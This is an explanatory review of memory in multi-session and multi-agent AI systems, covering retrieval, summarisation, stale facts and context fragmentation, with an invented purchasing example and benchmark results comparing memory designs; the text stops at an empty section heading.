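# Context fragmentation and memory failures in multi-session and multi-agent AI systems

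## What are agent memory and context fragmentation?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads some text, calls a tool (such as a web search, a database query or a payment), reads the result, and repeats this until the task is done. Agent memory is information that outlasts a single call to the model and can reach the model again later. *Agent memory*, an overview for developers from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), defines it in nearly the same way. Context fragmentation is a memory failure in which information that an agent has to consider together is split across different sessions, stores or agents, so the model never has all of it in its input at once.

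### A model that keeps nothing

A language model retains nothing between calls. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Conversation state* describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". A chat seems continuous only because the application resends the earlier messages with each new one. The *context* is the text that goes in with a call, including instructions, conversation, tool results and anything fetched from storage. The *context window* is the most text a model can take in for one call.

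A model stores a lot of knowledge in its parameters, the numbers set during training. *Context Lake* (2026), a paper on shared memory for agents, points out that nobody can correct a fact there the way they would correct a row in a database, and that agents running at the same time cannot see each other's contexts. An agent can therefore take account of last Thursday's decision only if an outside program saved it and now puts it back into the context.

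A *session* is one continuous run or conversation. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes how an agent usually receives a task, works on it, answers and resets, losing whatever it learned. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026), a paper on scholarly work with AI, therefore treats persistence across sessions as a feature of the product rather than the model.

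### From writing to use

The outside program writes information, stores it, retrieves it, and passes what it retrieves to the model. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) built simple versions of the common designs to compare them, and their set-up shows what each step involves. They used LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten conversations, each with about 600 turns spread over many sessions.

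An agent can store a session as raw text, extracted facts or a summary. Storing raw text takes the least computation. Yuan and colleagues cut conversations into chunks of three turns, with speakers' names and times attached, which requires no model calls. To extract facts, a model reads the session and lists short statements, each meant to make sense without the original conversation. The extraction prompt includes the warning that "missing a fact means it's lost forever". The model is then prompted to compare each new statement with similar ones already in the store and decide whether to add it, replace an old one or do nothing. Alternatively, a model can summarize each session in one paragraph. Extraction and summary both discard text before anyone knows what a later question will need.

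**Storing.** The *memory store* is the set of files or the database that holds all this. Most systems use a vector index, explained below, according to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026); others use tables, graphs or plain text logs that a person can read. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) lists tool logs, users' corrections and half-finished plans among the store's untidy contents.

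A memory store soon outgrows the context window, so the program has to choose which entries to retrieve. *Keyword search* scores each entry by the words it shares with the query. The standard formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight than common ones, gives each repetition of a word less credit than the last, and adjusts for length so that long entries don't score higher just because they contain more words. Keyword search works well for exact strings such as invoice numbers and file names, but it fails when the entry and the query use different words for the same thing.

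*Embedding similarity* deals with that case. A second model turns every text into a list of numbers, 1,536 of them in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The score of a stored entry *m* for a query *q* is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\cos(q,m)=\frac{q\cdot m}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the directions are the same and near 0 when they are unrelated. A search for "vendor approved" can now find "supplier cleared", but it can also rank a sentence on the right topic above the sentence that contains the answer.

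*Top-k selection* then sorts the entries by score and puts the best *k* into the context. Yuan and colleagues set *k* at five, and the program returned five entries whether the store held one useful entry or twenty, so some irrelevant entries were unavoidable. In the best of their nine configurations, a judging model found only 29.4% of the returned entries relevant. This hybrid configuration pooled the ten best entries from each of the two search methods and had a language model pick five.

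Some designs also reward freshness. In sample code by Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a textbook, the score of an entry written *h* hours ago is

$$0.7\cos(q,m)+0.3\,e^{-0.01h}$$

With these weights, a week-old entry needs a cosine similarity about 0.35 higher than a new entry's to rank above it. This is useful if the new entry replaces the old one, but harmful if the old entry is a decision still in force and the new one is somebody thinking aloud. AAIF warns against the second case.

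All of these methods need a query, and the user's own words often make a bad one. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" The agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, but a search for the most similar sentence may well return something else.

**Using.** Finally, the program pastes the chosen entries into the prompt and the model answers or acts. *Recall* is the share of the needed items that retrieval returned. A *use failure* is a wrong answer or action even though the needed information was in the context. Researchers differ on how to separate retrieval failures from use failures. Yuan and colleagues count a failure as one of retrieval even when the search worked but the stored entry lacked the necessary detail. They count it as one of use if at least one relevant entry reached the model, even if the question needed two. Any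 test of the claim that weak recall is not the main fault in agent memory needs to account for such definitions.

### The main kinds of memory

Products put these parts together in different ways, and developers call all the results "memory". Four kinds cover most of what follows.

*Retrieval over raw history* keeps transcripts and documents unchanged and searches them on demand. A person can therefore check the original wording, but the system can use only what the search finds.

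*Notes kept whole in the prompt* need no search. Roitman describes a "hot" tier of at most twenty entries, and his sample code pastes the latest ten into the model's instructions at every turn. The model always receives these notes, but they add to the length of every call, so they have to stay short. *Compaction* produces something similar. When a session grows too long for the context window, a model replaces the older history with a summary. AAIF observes that a mistaken conclusion can survive in such a summary after the material behind it has gone from the context.

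*Stores that a model writes and edits* are more automatic. Mem0 and LangMem, two widely known memory libraries, extract facts from conversations and later merge, revise or delete them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes itself notes about corrections and preferences it comes across. The hard part is deciding what to keep. As AAIF notes, a user who picks Python for one prototype has not stated a lasting preference for it, but an extraction step can easily record the choice as one.

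*Plain project files* are the simplest kind of agent memory and in some respects the easiest to manage. AGENTS.md is a text file in a code repository where people record build commands, tests and conventions for any agent that works there. CLAUDE.md serves the same purpose for Claude Code. People can read these files, edit them and compare versions. They also accumulate old decisions, and if an agent writes its own guesses into the same file, a guess can be mistaken for an approved rule. Practitioners recommend many habits for using such files, including writing documents that brief the next session. When *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* looked into this advice, no study had established how many people follow it or how much overhead it adds.

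Systems with more than one agent also need a way to pass information between agents. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes three common arrangements: the program copies one agent's context into the next agent's prompt, the agents exchange messages in a fixed format, or they read and write a shared store. A *handoff* is the summary, plan or message that one agent uses to pass its work to another.

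### One approval, three sessions, two agents

An invented case shows how this goes wrong. Priya manages an office and wants to buy brochures from a printing firm called Halden. Her intake agent registers new vendors, and her purchasing agent places orders.

1. On Monday Priya asks the intake agent to register Halden. The agent saves a note: approval pending with finance.
2. On Thursday the finance director tells the intake agent that Halden is approved, on condition that it signs the data-protection contract before the first order. The agent sends Halden the contract. Halden does not return it.
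3. The following Tuesday Priya asks the purchasing agent: "Can you get the brochures printed this week?"

The purchasing agent should hold the order and tell her that the approval takes effect only when Halden signs, and that Halden has not signed. At least five faults can prevent the agent from doing this.

**The fact is not found.** Priya's question does not mention Halden, finance or approval, so the search returns five entries about the brochure's design and misses Thursday's decision, which is still in the store. The purchasing agent reports that it has no approved printer. This is low recall, and a better query or a better search would fix it.

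**The necessary facts are stored in different places.** Suppose the purchasing agent does find Thursday's decision and its condition. Only the intake agent's private notes record that the contract is still unsigned. Even if each agent perfectly recalls its own correct records, neither has enough information to answer Priya. If the purchasing agent assumes that five days were enough for a signature, it will send the order. *Global Coherence* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, reports that when tasks depended on an event hidden from the agents, more reasoning, more roles and more samples did not raise results significantly above chance, but adding one sentence of context solved the tasks.

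The search returns Monday's note, and the purchasing agent tells Priya to wait for finance. The note is a *stale fact*: it was true when the intake agent wrote it, but a newer one has since replaced it. If Thursday's decision is also in the context, the result is *contamination*, and the model has to work out which is current. Here the mistake delays Priya by a few days. If finance had approved Halden on Monday and withdrawn the approval on Thursday, the same fault would have sent money to a vendor that finance had rejected.

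**The condition has dropped off.** At the end of Thursday's session, a model writes the summary "Finance approved Halden," omitting the condition that Halden must sign a contract. The purchasing agent finds the summary at once and places the order. Better search can't help because the store no longer contains the condition. Compaction and handoffs can cause the same loss; *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) mentions a summariser that drops a critical warning during compression. Fact extraction can also separate the condition from the approval without deleting either, by saving "Finance approved Halden" and "Halden must sign a contract" as two statements, only one of which the search returns. Memory tests may not detect these failures. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary can lose the one date or identifier that a later action needs and still score well on aggregate recall.

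**The agent acts on a note the user cannot see.** Some months ago Priya said of another vendor, in a hurry, "Finance said yes, just go ahead." The intake agent recorded this as a standing preference to treat finance approvals as final and not recheck conditions. On Tuesday the program places that note in the purchasing agent's context next to the full and current decision, and the agent orders the brochures. Priya's screen shows only her request and a receipt. To her, this looks the same as the case of the lost condition, though the remedy is different, and she cannot object to a note she does not know exists. To find the cause, somebody would need the note's *provenance* (where it came from, when the agent wrote it, and how it changed) and a *context record*, a saved list of the items that entered that call and their versions.

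### What "context fragmentation" means

"Context fragmentation" is a loose practitioners' label whose meaning varies from writer to writer. In *Transformer-XL*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019) used it for a problem in training language models. Developers cut the training text into fixed-length segments without regard for sentence boundaries, so the model lacked the information it needed to predict the first few symbols of each segment. *Conversations in Space* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, uses it to mean that relevant information is scattered through a conversation's history and the user has to scroll to find it. Teradata, which sells data platforms, has a page titled *Context fragmentation* that applies the term to business data and definitions spread across a firm's systems and departments, and also to splitting documents into chunks for search.

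Here, context fragmentation means only that information an agent must consider together is spread over sessions, stores or agents, and no single call contains all of it. A firm can keep its records in ten databases without fragmentation, provided the program gathers the right pieces before the model has to decide. Of Priya's five problems, the unsigned contract in the other agent's notes is the clear case of fragmentation. The stale "pending" is not fragmentation in itself, because the current decision may be in the same store and even in the same context. The condition that the summary left out is not fragmentation either if no other copy of it exists, because there is nothing left to bring together.

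## Is weak recall the main cause of memory failures?

Developers should focus on improving search if weak recall is the main cause of memory failures, but otherwise better search will leave most of the errors in place. Experiments published in 2026 support both views, mostly because the tested systems store memories differently and researchers asked them different kinds of questions.

### Evidence that recall is the bottleneck

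Yuan and colleagues make the best case that weak recall is the main cause. They combined three ways of writing memories with three ways of retrieving them and tested each of the nine combinations on 1,540 LoCoMo questions. GPT-5-mini wrote the answers, and a language model judged them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Stored as | Keyword search | Embedding similarity | Hybrid search |
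|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | 59.2 | 77.9 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 49.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Session summaries | 62.7 | 70.1 | 73.3 |

Moving from keyword search to hybrid search raised average accuracy by 20 points, from 57.1% to 77.2%. Yuan and colleagues report that the storage format changed accuracy by only 3 to 8 points, but in their results summaries beat extracted facts by 13 points under keyword search. Averaged over the three search methods, the best and worst formats differed by about 6 points, so the choice of search mattered roughly three times as much. Raw chunks, which need the least processing, were the most accurate format under both of the better search methods.

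Retrieval failures also produced more wrong answers than use failures did. Depending on the combination, they occurred on 11% to 46% of all questions, compared with 4% to 8% for use failures. Accuracy was also strongly correlated with retrieval precision, the share of the five returned entries that a judge found relevant (0.98 across the nine combinations). Precision differs from recall, but the two tend to rise and fall together when the number of returned entries is fixed.

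But this count of retrieval failures includes details missing from the store, so it partly reflects how the memories were written. With hybrid search, the retrieval failure rate was 11.4% for raw chunks, 15.1% for extracted facts and 18.2% for summaries. The search method was the same, so some of the increase is probably due to information the model left out when writing the facts and summaries. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this loss separately. They also tested only one model on one benchmark.

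Use failures also made up a larger share of the wrong answers as search improved. They accounted for about 8% in the worst combination, extracted facts with keyword search, and a third in the best, raw chunks with hybrid search.

### What the usual benchmarks measure

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen et al., 2026) checked whether this pattern comes partly from the tests. It examined LoCoMo and three other memory benchmarks (LongMemEval, STALE and PersonaMem), recording for each question whether the retrieved text contained enough evidence and whether the answer was right. Depending on the benchmark, 47% to 66% of questions had too little evidence and a wrong answer, while only 6% to 14% had enough evidence and a wrong answer.

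This agrees with the LoCoMo experiment and suggests a reason for its result. In many of these benchmarks, the search returns a sentence that states the answer, and the model has little to do except repeat it, so the questions can't reveal many use failures.

Xiang and colleagues therefore wrote questions that require more than finding the right memory. In some, for example, a user's old preference for a product conflicts with evidence that another is better. They tested seven memory systems. When Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote the answers, 61% to 62% of the errors in three of the systems (Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem) came after the system had retrieved the right memory.

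Retrieving more could even lower accuracy. On the questions with conflicting evidence, the model answered correctly 70% of the time when Mem0's search returned only the evidence, which happened in only about 3% of cases, and 36% of the time when it also returned the old preference. A-Mem always returned both, and the model answered 26% of the questions correctly.

The 61% figure, like those from LoCoMo, is not universal. Xiang and colleagues chose cases in which a retrieved memory could mislead, and they kept the conversations to about ten turns, partly so that retrieval would not be hard. Even within these limits, the systems failed in different ways. On 83% of the conflict questions, a plain search over raw text found the necessary material, but the model still answered wrongly. On 96% of them, LightMem failed to find the material and the model answered wrongly.

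### Separating writing, retrieval and use

A two-way split between retrieval and use hides whatever a model lost while writing. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, separate all three stages. Their benchmark, AgingBench, puts the same questions to an agent under three conditions:

- **P1, the agent as it is.** The agent uses its own store and its own search.
- **P2, perfect retrieval.** The program hands the agent every item in its own store that bears on the question.
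- **P3, perfect evidence.** The program bypasses the store and hands over the original passages from the conversations.

In P2 and P3 the program also includes the competing items, such as an uncle's library card number next to the user's own, without marking which is right. The differences in accuracy then give three kinds of error:

$$\text{read error}=\mathrm{Acc}_{P2}-\mathrm{Acc}_{P1}$$

$$\text{write error}=\mathrm{Acc}_{P3}-\mathrm{Acc}_{P2}$$

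$$\text{use error}=1-\mathrm{Acc}_{P3}$$

"Read error" means a failure of retrieval here, not a misreading by the model.

In a hypothetical example, an agent answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. It would answer 72 with perfect retrieval from its own store, and 96 if given the original passages. Read errors therefore account for 12 of the 40 wrong answers, write errors for 24 and use errors for 4. An analyst who recognised only retrieval and use failures, and counted missing details as retrieval failures, would blame retrieval for about 36 of the 40, although perfect retrieval would fix only 12.

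P2 does not apply to some memories because they go into the prompt whole, leaving no search to replace. In those cases, Zhu and colleagues count a wrong answer as a write error if the correct value is absent from the memory text, and as a read error if it is present but the model missed it. Such a read error is a use failure under the definitions used here. The researchers present the overall method as a way to find the stage that needs repair, not as proof of what caused an error.

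One of their cases shows why the stage matters. A user mentions early on that her budget app, PennyTrack, works with ZephyrBank. Much later she mentions Alex's app, CoinWatch, and then remarks that "it" works with StarlingBank. At session 50, Zhu and colleagues asked seven memory systems which banking service the user's own app works with, and six answered StarlingBank. Perfect retrieval from the existing store corrected the answer for three of the six, but the other three needed the original passages. One of those three, Mem0, had stored the names of both apps, but none of its entries connected ZephyrBank with PennyTrack.

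The plain search over raw text had found the sentences about ZephyrBank and StarlingBank but missed the passage that identified CoinWatch as Alex's. Zhu and colleagues call this a retrieval error because a fuller search fixes it, but Yuan and colleagues would call it a use failure because the sentence about ZephyrBank had reached the model.

When gpt-6-luna, a recent OpenAI model, was given all the evidence in clean passages, it failed only 2% to 3% of the time at session 50 (the use error). Zhu and colleagues then mixed the same passages into the material that the agent would have had in its context. The use error rose to between 8% and 20% for five systems that extract or rewrite memories, with Mem0 the highest, but stayed at 2% for the search over raw text. A test that supplies only clean evidence can therefore make use failures look rarer than they are in practice.

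### How ten memory systems decline

AgingBench also tracks how an agent's reliability changes as its history grows. Zhu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of decline and measure each one differently.

- **Compression** is the loss of information as a model writes and rewrites the memory. The measure is the share of facts no longer in memory at session 50.
- **Interference** occurs when a fact is still in the store but similar entries crowd it out. The measure is the fall in accuracy between sessions 8 and 50, counting only facts that are still there.
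- **Revision** failures occur when a value has changed and the agent gives a different version from the current one. The measure is the share of changed values answered in this way.
- **Maintenance** losses follow an operation on the agent itself. Here, the researchers replaced the model that writes the memory at session 30 and counted how many more stored facts disappeared than in a run without the replacement.

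They tested ten memory systems on 18 simulated histories each. A history had 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), set in surroundings such as a research project or a household. The researchers planted all the facts in the first eight sessions and added competing statements later. Answers were names or numbers, which a program could check without a judging model. These are the results with gpt-6-luna both maintaining the memory and answering:

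| System | What it keeps | Facts lost (%) | Accuracy drop on kept facts (points) | Wrong version given (%) | Extra loss after model change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Raw text | 0 | 37 | 54 | 0 |
| HippoRAG 2 | Raw text with a graph index | 0 | 27 | 59 | 0 |
| Self-managed | Notes edited after each session | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Summarize | One summary, rewritten each session | 56 | 21 | 13 | 24 |
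| Consolidating | Latest session plus a summary of the rest | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |
| A-Mem | A linked note for each turn | 0 | 36 | 74 | 0 |
| MemoryOS | Dialogue pages, topic summaries, user profile | 0 | 22 | 85 | 0 |
| LightMem | Facts extracted from shortened turns | 1 | 23 | 52 | 0 |
| SimpleMem | Extracted memory units | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts, updated or deleted | 8 | 18 | 35 | 1 |

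Naive RAG, which searches raw text, failed almost entirely because of weak recall. Its store kept every fact and none of them changed, but accuracy fell by 37 points as similar statements about other people accumulated. This failure is hard to notice from the answers alone. With gpt-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, the agent rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave another person's value.

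Consolidation failed in almost the opposite way. It rarely produced the wrong version of a fact that had changed, but by session 50 it had lost nearly all the facts that had never changed, and better search could not recover them.

No system is best on all four measures, as Zhu and colleagues conclude, but some come close. SimpleMem's worst figure in the table is 11. When Anthropic's claude-haiku-5.5 replaced gpt-6-luna, the self-managed notes had no figure above 4. The trade-off between keeping facts and finding them is common among these designs, but these results suggest it may be avoidable.

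### A stronger model repairs only the stages it performs

The choice of model made a very large difference to some systems and almost none to others. The table gives accuracy on the planted facts at session 50, including a reference case with the whole history in context.

| System | gpt-4o-mini (%) | gpt-6-luna (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 8 | 94 |
| Self-managed notes | 19 | 87 |
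| Naive RAG | 58 | 62 |
| Consolidating | 7 | 2 |

Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that a stronger model fixes failures only in the stages it performs. In Naive RAG, the model writes the search queries and reads the results, but the index determines which passages it receives, and a stronger model can't use a passage that the index doesn't return. In the self-managed notes, the model also chooses what to record and delete, so its ability affects what the memory contains. Consolidating limits its summary to about 2% of the words in the history it replaces, which was too short for either model to fit the facts.

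In these runs the same model wrote the memory and answered the questions, so the improvement could have come from either task. The test that replaced the memory-writing model at session 30 separates the two, because the answering model stayed the same. When gpt-4o-mini took over notes that gpt-6-luna had kept, the share of stored facts lost was 18 percentage points higher than in the control run. When gpt-6-luna took over from gpt-4o-mini, the share was 21 points lower. Replacing the model made little difference in systems that search a store.

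Some questions stay hard even with perfect recall. In histories of 200 sessions, Zhu and colleagues asked how many different values an attribute had taken so far, for example how many coworking spaces the user had used. With the whole history in context, gpt-6-luna was right 92% of the time when there had been six values and 6% when there had been thirty. With thirty values, it could still name the current one 83% of the time. The history included every change but not the total, so the model had to find and count the changes itself. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a system should keep such totals in a structured record and update them as it writes.

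The histories are synthetic, and the split into three types of error uses only one answering model, so it would help to look for the same pattern in real histories and with other models.

### The same history, stored two ways

Goyal and Ray (2026) directly compare memory formats in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*. They used 48 synthetic histories with 160 questions each, and the answers were random codes that a model could not know from training. They stored each history in several formats, including raw passages with a search index and notes written by a model. Two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the notes and answered the questions.

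They used essentially the same subtractions as AgingBench to divide the gap between each format's accuracy and a perfect score. For raw passages, which fell 45 points short, retrieval accounted for 81% of the gap, writing for 1% and the answering model for 18%. For notes, which fell 58 points short, retrieval accounted for 6%, writing for 80% and the answering model for 14%. Only the form of the memory differed between the two, since the histories, questions and models were the same, and changing it from raw passages to notes moved the main fault from retrieval to writing.

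The 81% depends on the search method, which was deliberately simple. It compared embeddings, returned eight passages without reranking them, and found the necessary evidence only about 60% of the time. Better search would reduce that share, but it could do little for the notes, where retrieval caused a loss of less than 4 points.

The quality of the notes depended heavily on which model wrote them. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes preserved 86% of the required evidence and Llama's preserved 65%, although Llama's were slightly longer. Qwen's accuracy fell by 13 points when it answered from Llama's notes instead of its own, and Llama's rose by 10 points when it answered from Qwen's. Rewriting the notes in the answering model's style did not help, which suggests that the problem was missing content rather than unfamiliar wording.

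Retrieval and writing errors also differ in how easily a developer can repair them. Goyal and Ray upgraded the embedding model used for search. Accuracy rose by 12 points when they re-embedded all passages, but by only 5 when they re-embedded half, because old and new embeddings are not properly comparable. The half-finished upgrade produced no error message. The full repair cost about 1.3 cents per history and worked every time.

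Notes were much harder to fix. Neither Qwen nor Llama could restore 90% of the accuracy that fresh notes would have given in any of the 48 histories when working only from the existing notes. With the original conversations, Qwen reached that level in 34 histories, but Llama never did because it hit its output limit before finishing. A team that deletes its transcripts after summarising them can no longer use the only repair method that worked in any of the histories.

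Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *MemFail*. They built sets of questions to provoke particular failures in Mem0, A-Mem, SimpleMem and the graph-based StructMem. A judging model then inspected both the store and the retrieved entries to find where each piece of information had been lost.

Questions that needed several facts mostly produced retrieval failures. If a user has mentioned fedoras, beanies and bucket hats in different conversations and asks which hats to pack, the search has to return all three. Conditional rules spread over several sentences mostly produced summarising failures. In one case, a character called Thorne built clockwork automatons only when his motivation was at least 8 out of 10. The stored entries mentioned the automatons and a motivation chart but not the threshold, so the model could only guess when asked about a day his motivation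 was 5.

Garg and colleagues also tested a system that stored every conversation word for word. This avoided summarising errors, but the system did badly when the answer required several scattered facts, because nothing linked them for the search. This resembles the trade-off in AgingBench. Retrieving more entries helped mainly on questions where retrieval was the problem.

The two studies partly disagree about whether stronger models help. Garg and colleagues found that a stronger model inside the memory system improved accuracy little or not at all, and sometimes reduced it, because the model wrote longer entries that cluttered the context. But SimpleMem, one of the systems they tested, improved a good deal with a newer model in AgingBench. One likely reason is that Garg and colleagues kept the answering model fixed, while most AgingBench runs changed both the model that writes the memories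 and the model that answers.

The researchers found few failures of reasoning after successful retrieval, and some of those may be mislabeled. In one example, Marek gives a carved coin only to people he has known for at least seven years, but the memory system stored that he is "usually ready" to do so after seven. Asked whether a friend of eight years will get the coin, the model answered "Probably — but not guaranteed." The researchers marked this as faulty reasoning because the expected answer was yes. But the memory system had added the word "usually", and even under the original rule, a friend of eight years might not get a coin.

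### Requests that do not name the memory

Most of these tests use direct questions, which make retrieval easier because they name what to search for. People more often ask agents to do tasks, so Zhu and colleagues rewrote their questions that way. For example, "Who is my current nutritionist?" became a request to draft an email to the nutritionist about a meal plan. Accuracy fell across the systems they tested, though most of the failed drafts still looked complete. When an agent had to search, the extra errors came from retrieval, because the agent had to work out what to look up. When the memory was already in the prompt, the model more often left the right name out of the email.

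*Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 400 tasks in which an agent must call a tool with the right values, such as a destination or a price limit, when the request leaves those values out. For example, a user might just write "book that flight". The score, F1, combines the share of supplied values that are correct with the share of required values that the agent supplied. The agent scored 10.0 out of 100 without any memory, 30.7 with the best ordinary search, and 53.8 with perfect retrieval.

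Even with perfect retrieval, the agent fell 46 points short of a full score, twice the gap between ordinary and perfect retrieval. That 23-point gap is still large, and Shen and colleagues read it as evidence that retrieval is the dominant bottleneck. Not all of the 46-point shortfall is a failure to use memory. The models often made up a plausible value when none had come up in conversation and the agent should have used the tool's default. They also garbled long addresses and identifiers.

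When Shen and colleagues sorted the errors by type, missed retrieval was the most common, even for the better memory systems. As the systems improved, the share of errors in which the agent retrieved the evidence but did not use it grew. The LoCoMo results show the same tendency. The models in *Mem2ActBench* are from the 2024 Qwen2.5 family, and newer ones may well make better use of what they retrieve.

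Weak recall is the first thing to suspect when an agent searches its own transcripts for a fact requested by name. If the agent works from summaries or extracted facts, it makes more sense to check first whether the information is in the store at all. Neither check is enough when the task requires the model to choose between conflicting memories, count changes or turn a remembered detail into an action, because the agent can fail even with everything it needs in its context.

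## Why does an outdated fact win over the current one, and what stops it?

An agent that keeps what it learns will eventually store several versions of the same fact. In AgingBench, agents that searched raw text often gave the wrong one. Some of these errors occur because search doesn't distinguish old versions from new ones, and the rest occur when the model receives both and picks the wrong one.

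### Why search cannot tell old from new

Suppose an agent stores "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later stores "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". A user then asks which team Sagan, a cyclist, rides for now. The question names Sagan but no team, so both statements match it about equally well.

Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, explains this in terms of embeddings. In simplified form, let *e* be the part of an embedding that represents Sagan and *vᵢ* the part that represents a team. The question is then roughly *e*, each stored statement is roughly *e* + *vᵢ*, and the match between them is

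$$q\cdot m_i\approx e\cdot e+e\cdot v_i$$

The first term is the same for every version. The second is a chance resemblance between the rider and the team, unrelated to dates. The word "now" doesn't help either, because both statements are in the present tense.

Murshed measured the effect using 892 real facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as people's teams, employers and political offices. Wikidata also records when each fact was true. The program stored the statements chronologically and kept the year as a separate label that the search did not read. On the 468 facts set aside for testing, embedding similarity returned an outdated version first for 53% of questions, and keyword search did so for 59%.

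Embedding similarity found the current version of a fact 46% of the time. That is close to chance, since a fact had 2.1 versions on average and a random pick would be right a little under half the time. For facts with three or more versions, embedding similarity found the current one 29% of the time.

For 97% of questions, however, the five best matches included both the current version and an outdated one.

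### What an outdated statement does to the answer

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested how much harm one outdated statement does when the current one is also present. They used a benchmark task in which the history is a list of numbered statements, and a later statement replaces an earlier one on the same point. For example, an early statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one names Thomas Kyd, so the right answer is Kyd.

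Two models answered each of 74 questions twice, using a different set of four statements each time. One set held the current statement and three unrelated ones. The other set replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated version. The prompt explained the numbering rule both times. Adding the outdated statement lowered accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% for the newer Qwen3-14B. The models gave the outdated value in all 50 of their wrong answers.

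Retrieving more text lowered accuracy in a test by Poikarayil and colleagues. When keyword search returned about 34 statements instead of 4, Qwen2.5's accuracy over all 100 questions in the history fell from 45% to 32%, even though the results always included the newest statement.

The benchmark's updates often contradict real facts, such as that Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, so the outdated value tends to be the one the model learned in training. The models may have chosen that value because it was familiar rather than because it was older, a serious confound that the researchers acknowledge. Using invented names, or histories in which the true value comes second, would separate the two explanations.

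Murshed's data help a little here because the changes are real. Murshed also gave two models small, hand-built contexts, with and without the year of each statement. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Context | Qwen2.5-14B, no years | GLM-4.6, no years | Qwen2.5-14B, years shown | GLM-4.6, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statements | 8.8 | 24.4 | – | – |
| Current statement only | 99.1 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 98.5 |
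| Current, then outdated | 31.4 | 59.2 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| Outdated, then current | 85.0 | 63.7 | 97.0 | 97.2 |

Qwen2.5 did 54 points better when the current statement came last. Familiarity can't explain this, since the two statements were the same in both orders. The model seems to have answered mostly with whatever it read last. But not all the low scores are failures of judgement, because without years, nothing in the context showed which statement was newer and the models could only guess. When the years were included, accuracy was above 92% in every arrangement.

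In the *Figaro* test, the numbers marked the newer statement about as clearly as years would, yet Qwen2.5-7B still failed on more than half the questions. The comparison is loose because the models and prompts differ, but it suggests that familiarity accounted for much of that failure and that 44.6% is too pessimistic an estimate for ordinary changes such as a new job or address.

### Why putting the newest version first is not enough

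The obvious fix is to sort the search results by date. When Murshed took the two most similar entries and put the more recent one first, the current version came first for 93% of questions, up from 46%, but the outdated version was still returned with it.

Murshed also tried looking up the name in the question in a list of known subjects and returning that subject's statements, newest first. One variant kept every statement, while the other replaced the old statement whenever a new version arrived. Qwen2.5-14B generated the answers in the table.

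| Method | Current version first (%) | Both versions in top five (%) | Correct, no years (%) | Correct, years shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 46.4 | 97.4 | 55.8 | 95.9 |
| Similarity, re-ranked by date | 92.5 | 97.4 | 32.9 | 95.7 |
| Name lookup, keeping all versions | 98.9 | 99.8 | 32.7 | 98.3 |
| Name lookup, replacing old versions | 98.9 | 0 | 98.3 | 98.3 |

The two name-lookup methods returned the same first statement for all 468 questions, so the difference in their answers must come from the other four results. That difference was 65.6 points for Qwen2.5 and 29.5 points for GLM-4.6. A benchmark that checks only the first result would rank the two methods as equal. A benchmark that checks whether the current version is anywhere in the top five would rank the worse method higher, because a store that keeps everything always contains the current version.

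Re-ranking by date lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy. The prompt listed the best match first, so re-ranking moved the outdated version closer to the question, where Qwen2.5 was most likely to use it. When Murshed listed the same results in reverse, accuracy rose from 32.9% to 70.3%. GLM-4.6, which is less sensitive to order, gained about 7 points from re-ranking with the best match listed first.

The last column matters most to a developer because showing the year beside each statement removed nearly all of the damage and added almost no overhead. This requires a store that returns reliable dates. When Murshed shuffled the dates among the statements, re-ranking put the current version first only 48% of the time, about the same as without re-ranking.

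### Letting a program apply the rule

Ordinary code can also choose the newest version. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tried this on the numbered-statement task that Poikarayil and colleagues used. GPT-4o-mini listed every retrieved statement that answered the question, along with its number. Code then returned the answer from the highest-numbered statement.

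Accuracy averaged 78.0%, compared with 67.2% when the model answered directly from the same ten retrieved statements. On the longest history, accuracy was 82%, compared with 61%.

The fixed rule contributed little, although an earlier version of the paper was titled *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*. When the model, rather than the code, picked from the list of candidates, it averaged 76.0% and scored the same 82% on the longest history. Most of the gain therefore came from making the model list the candidates before either the model or the code chose one. The direct method also used a different prompt and more random sampling, so the experiment doesn't show exactly which change helped.

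Code still has practical advantages, because it always makes the same choice from the same list and a person can inspect that list afterwards. On 45 questions about changed information from the LongMemEval benchmark, the new method answered 26 correctly and the direct method 29, a difference that could easily be chance. But the rule has to fit the question. One question that only the direct method got right was about the user's *previous* status, which a rule that always picks the newest value can't return.

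### Knowing that two statements concern the same thing

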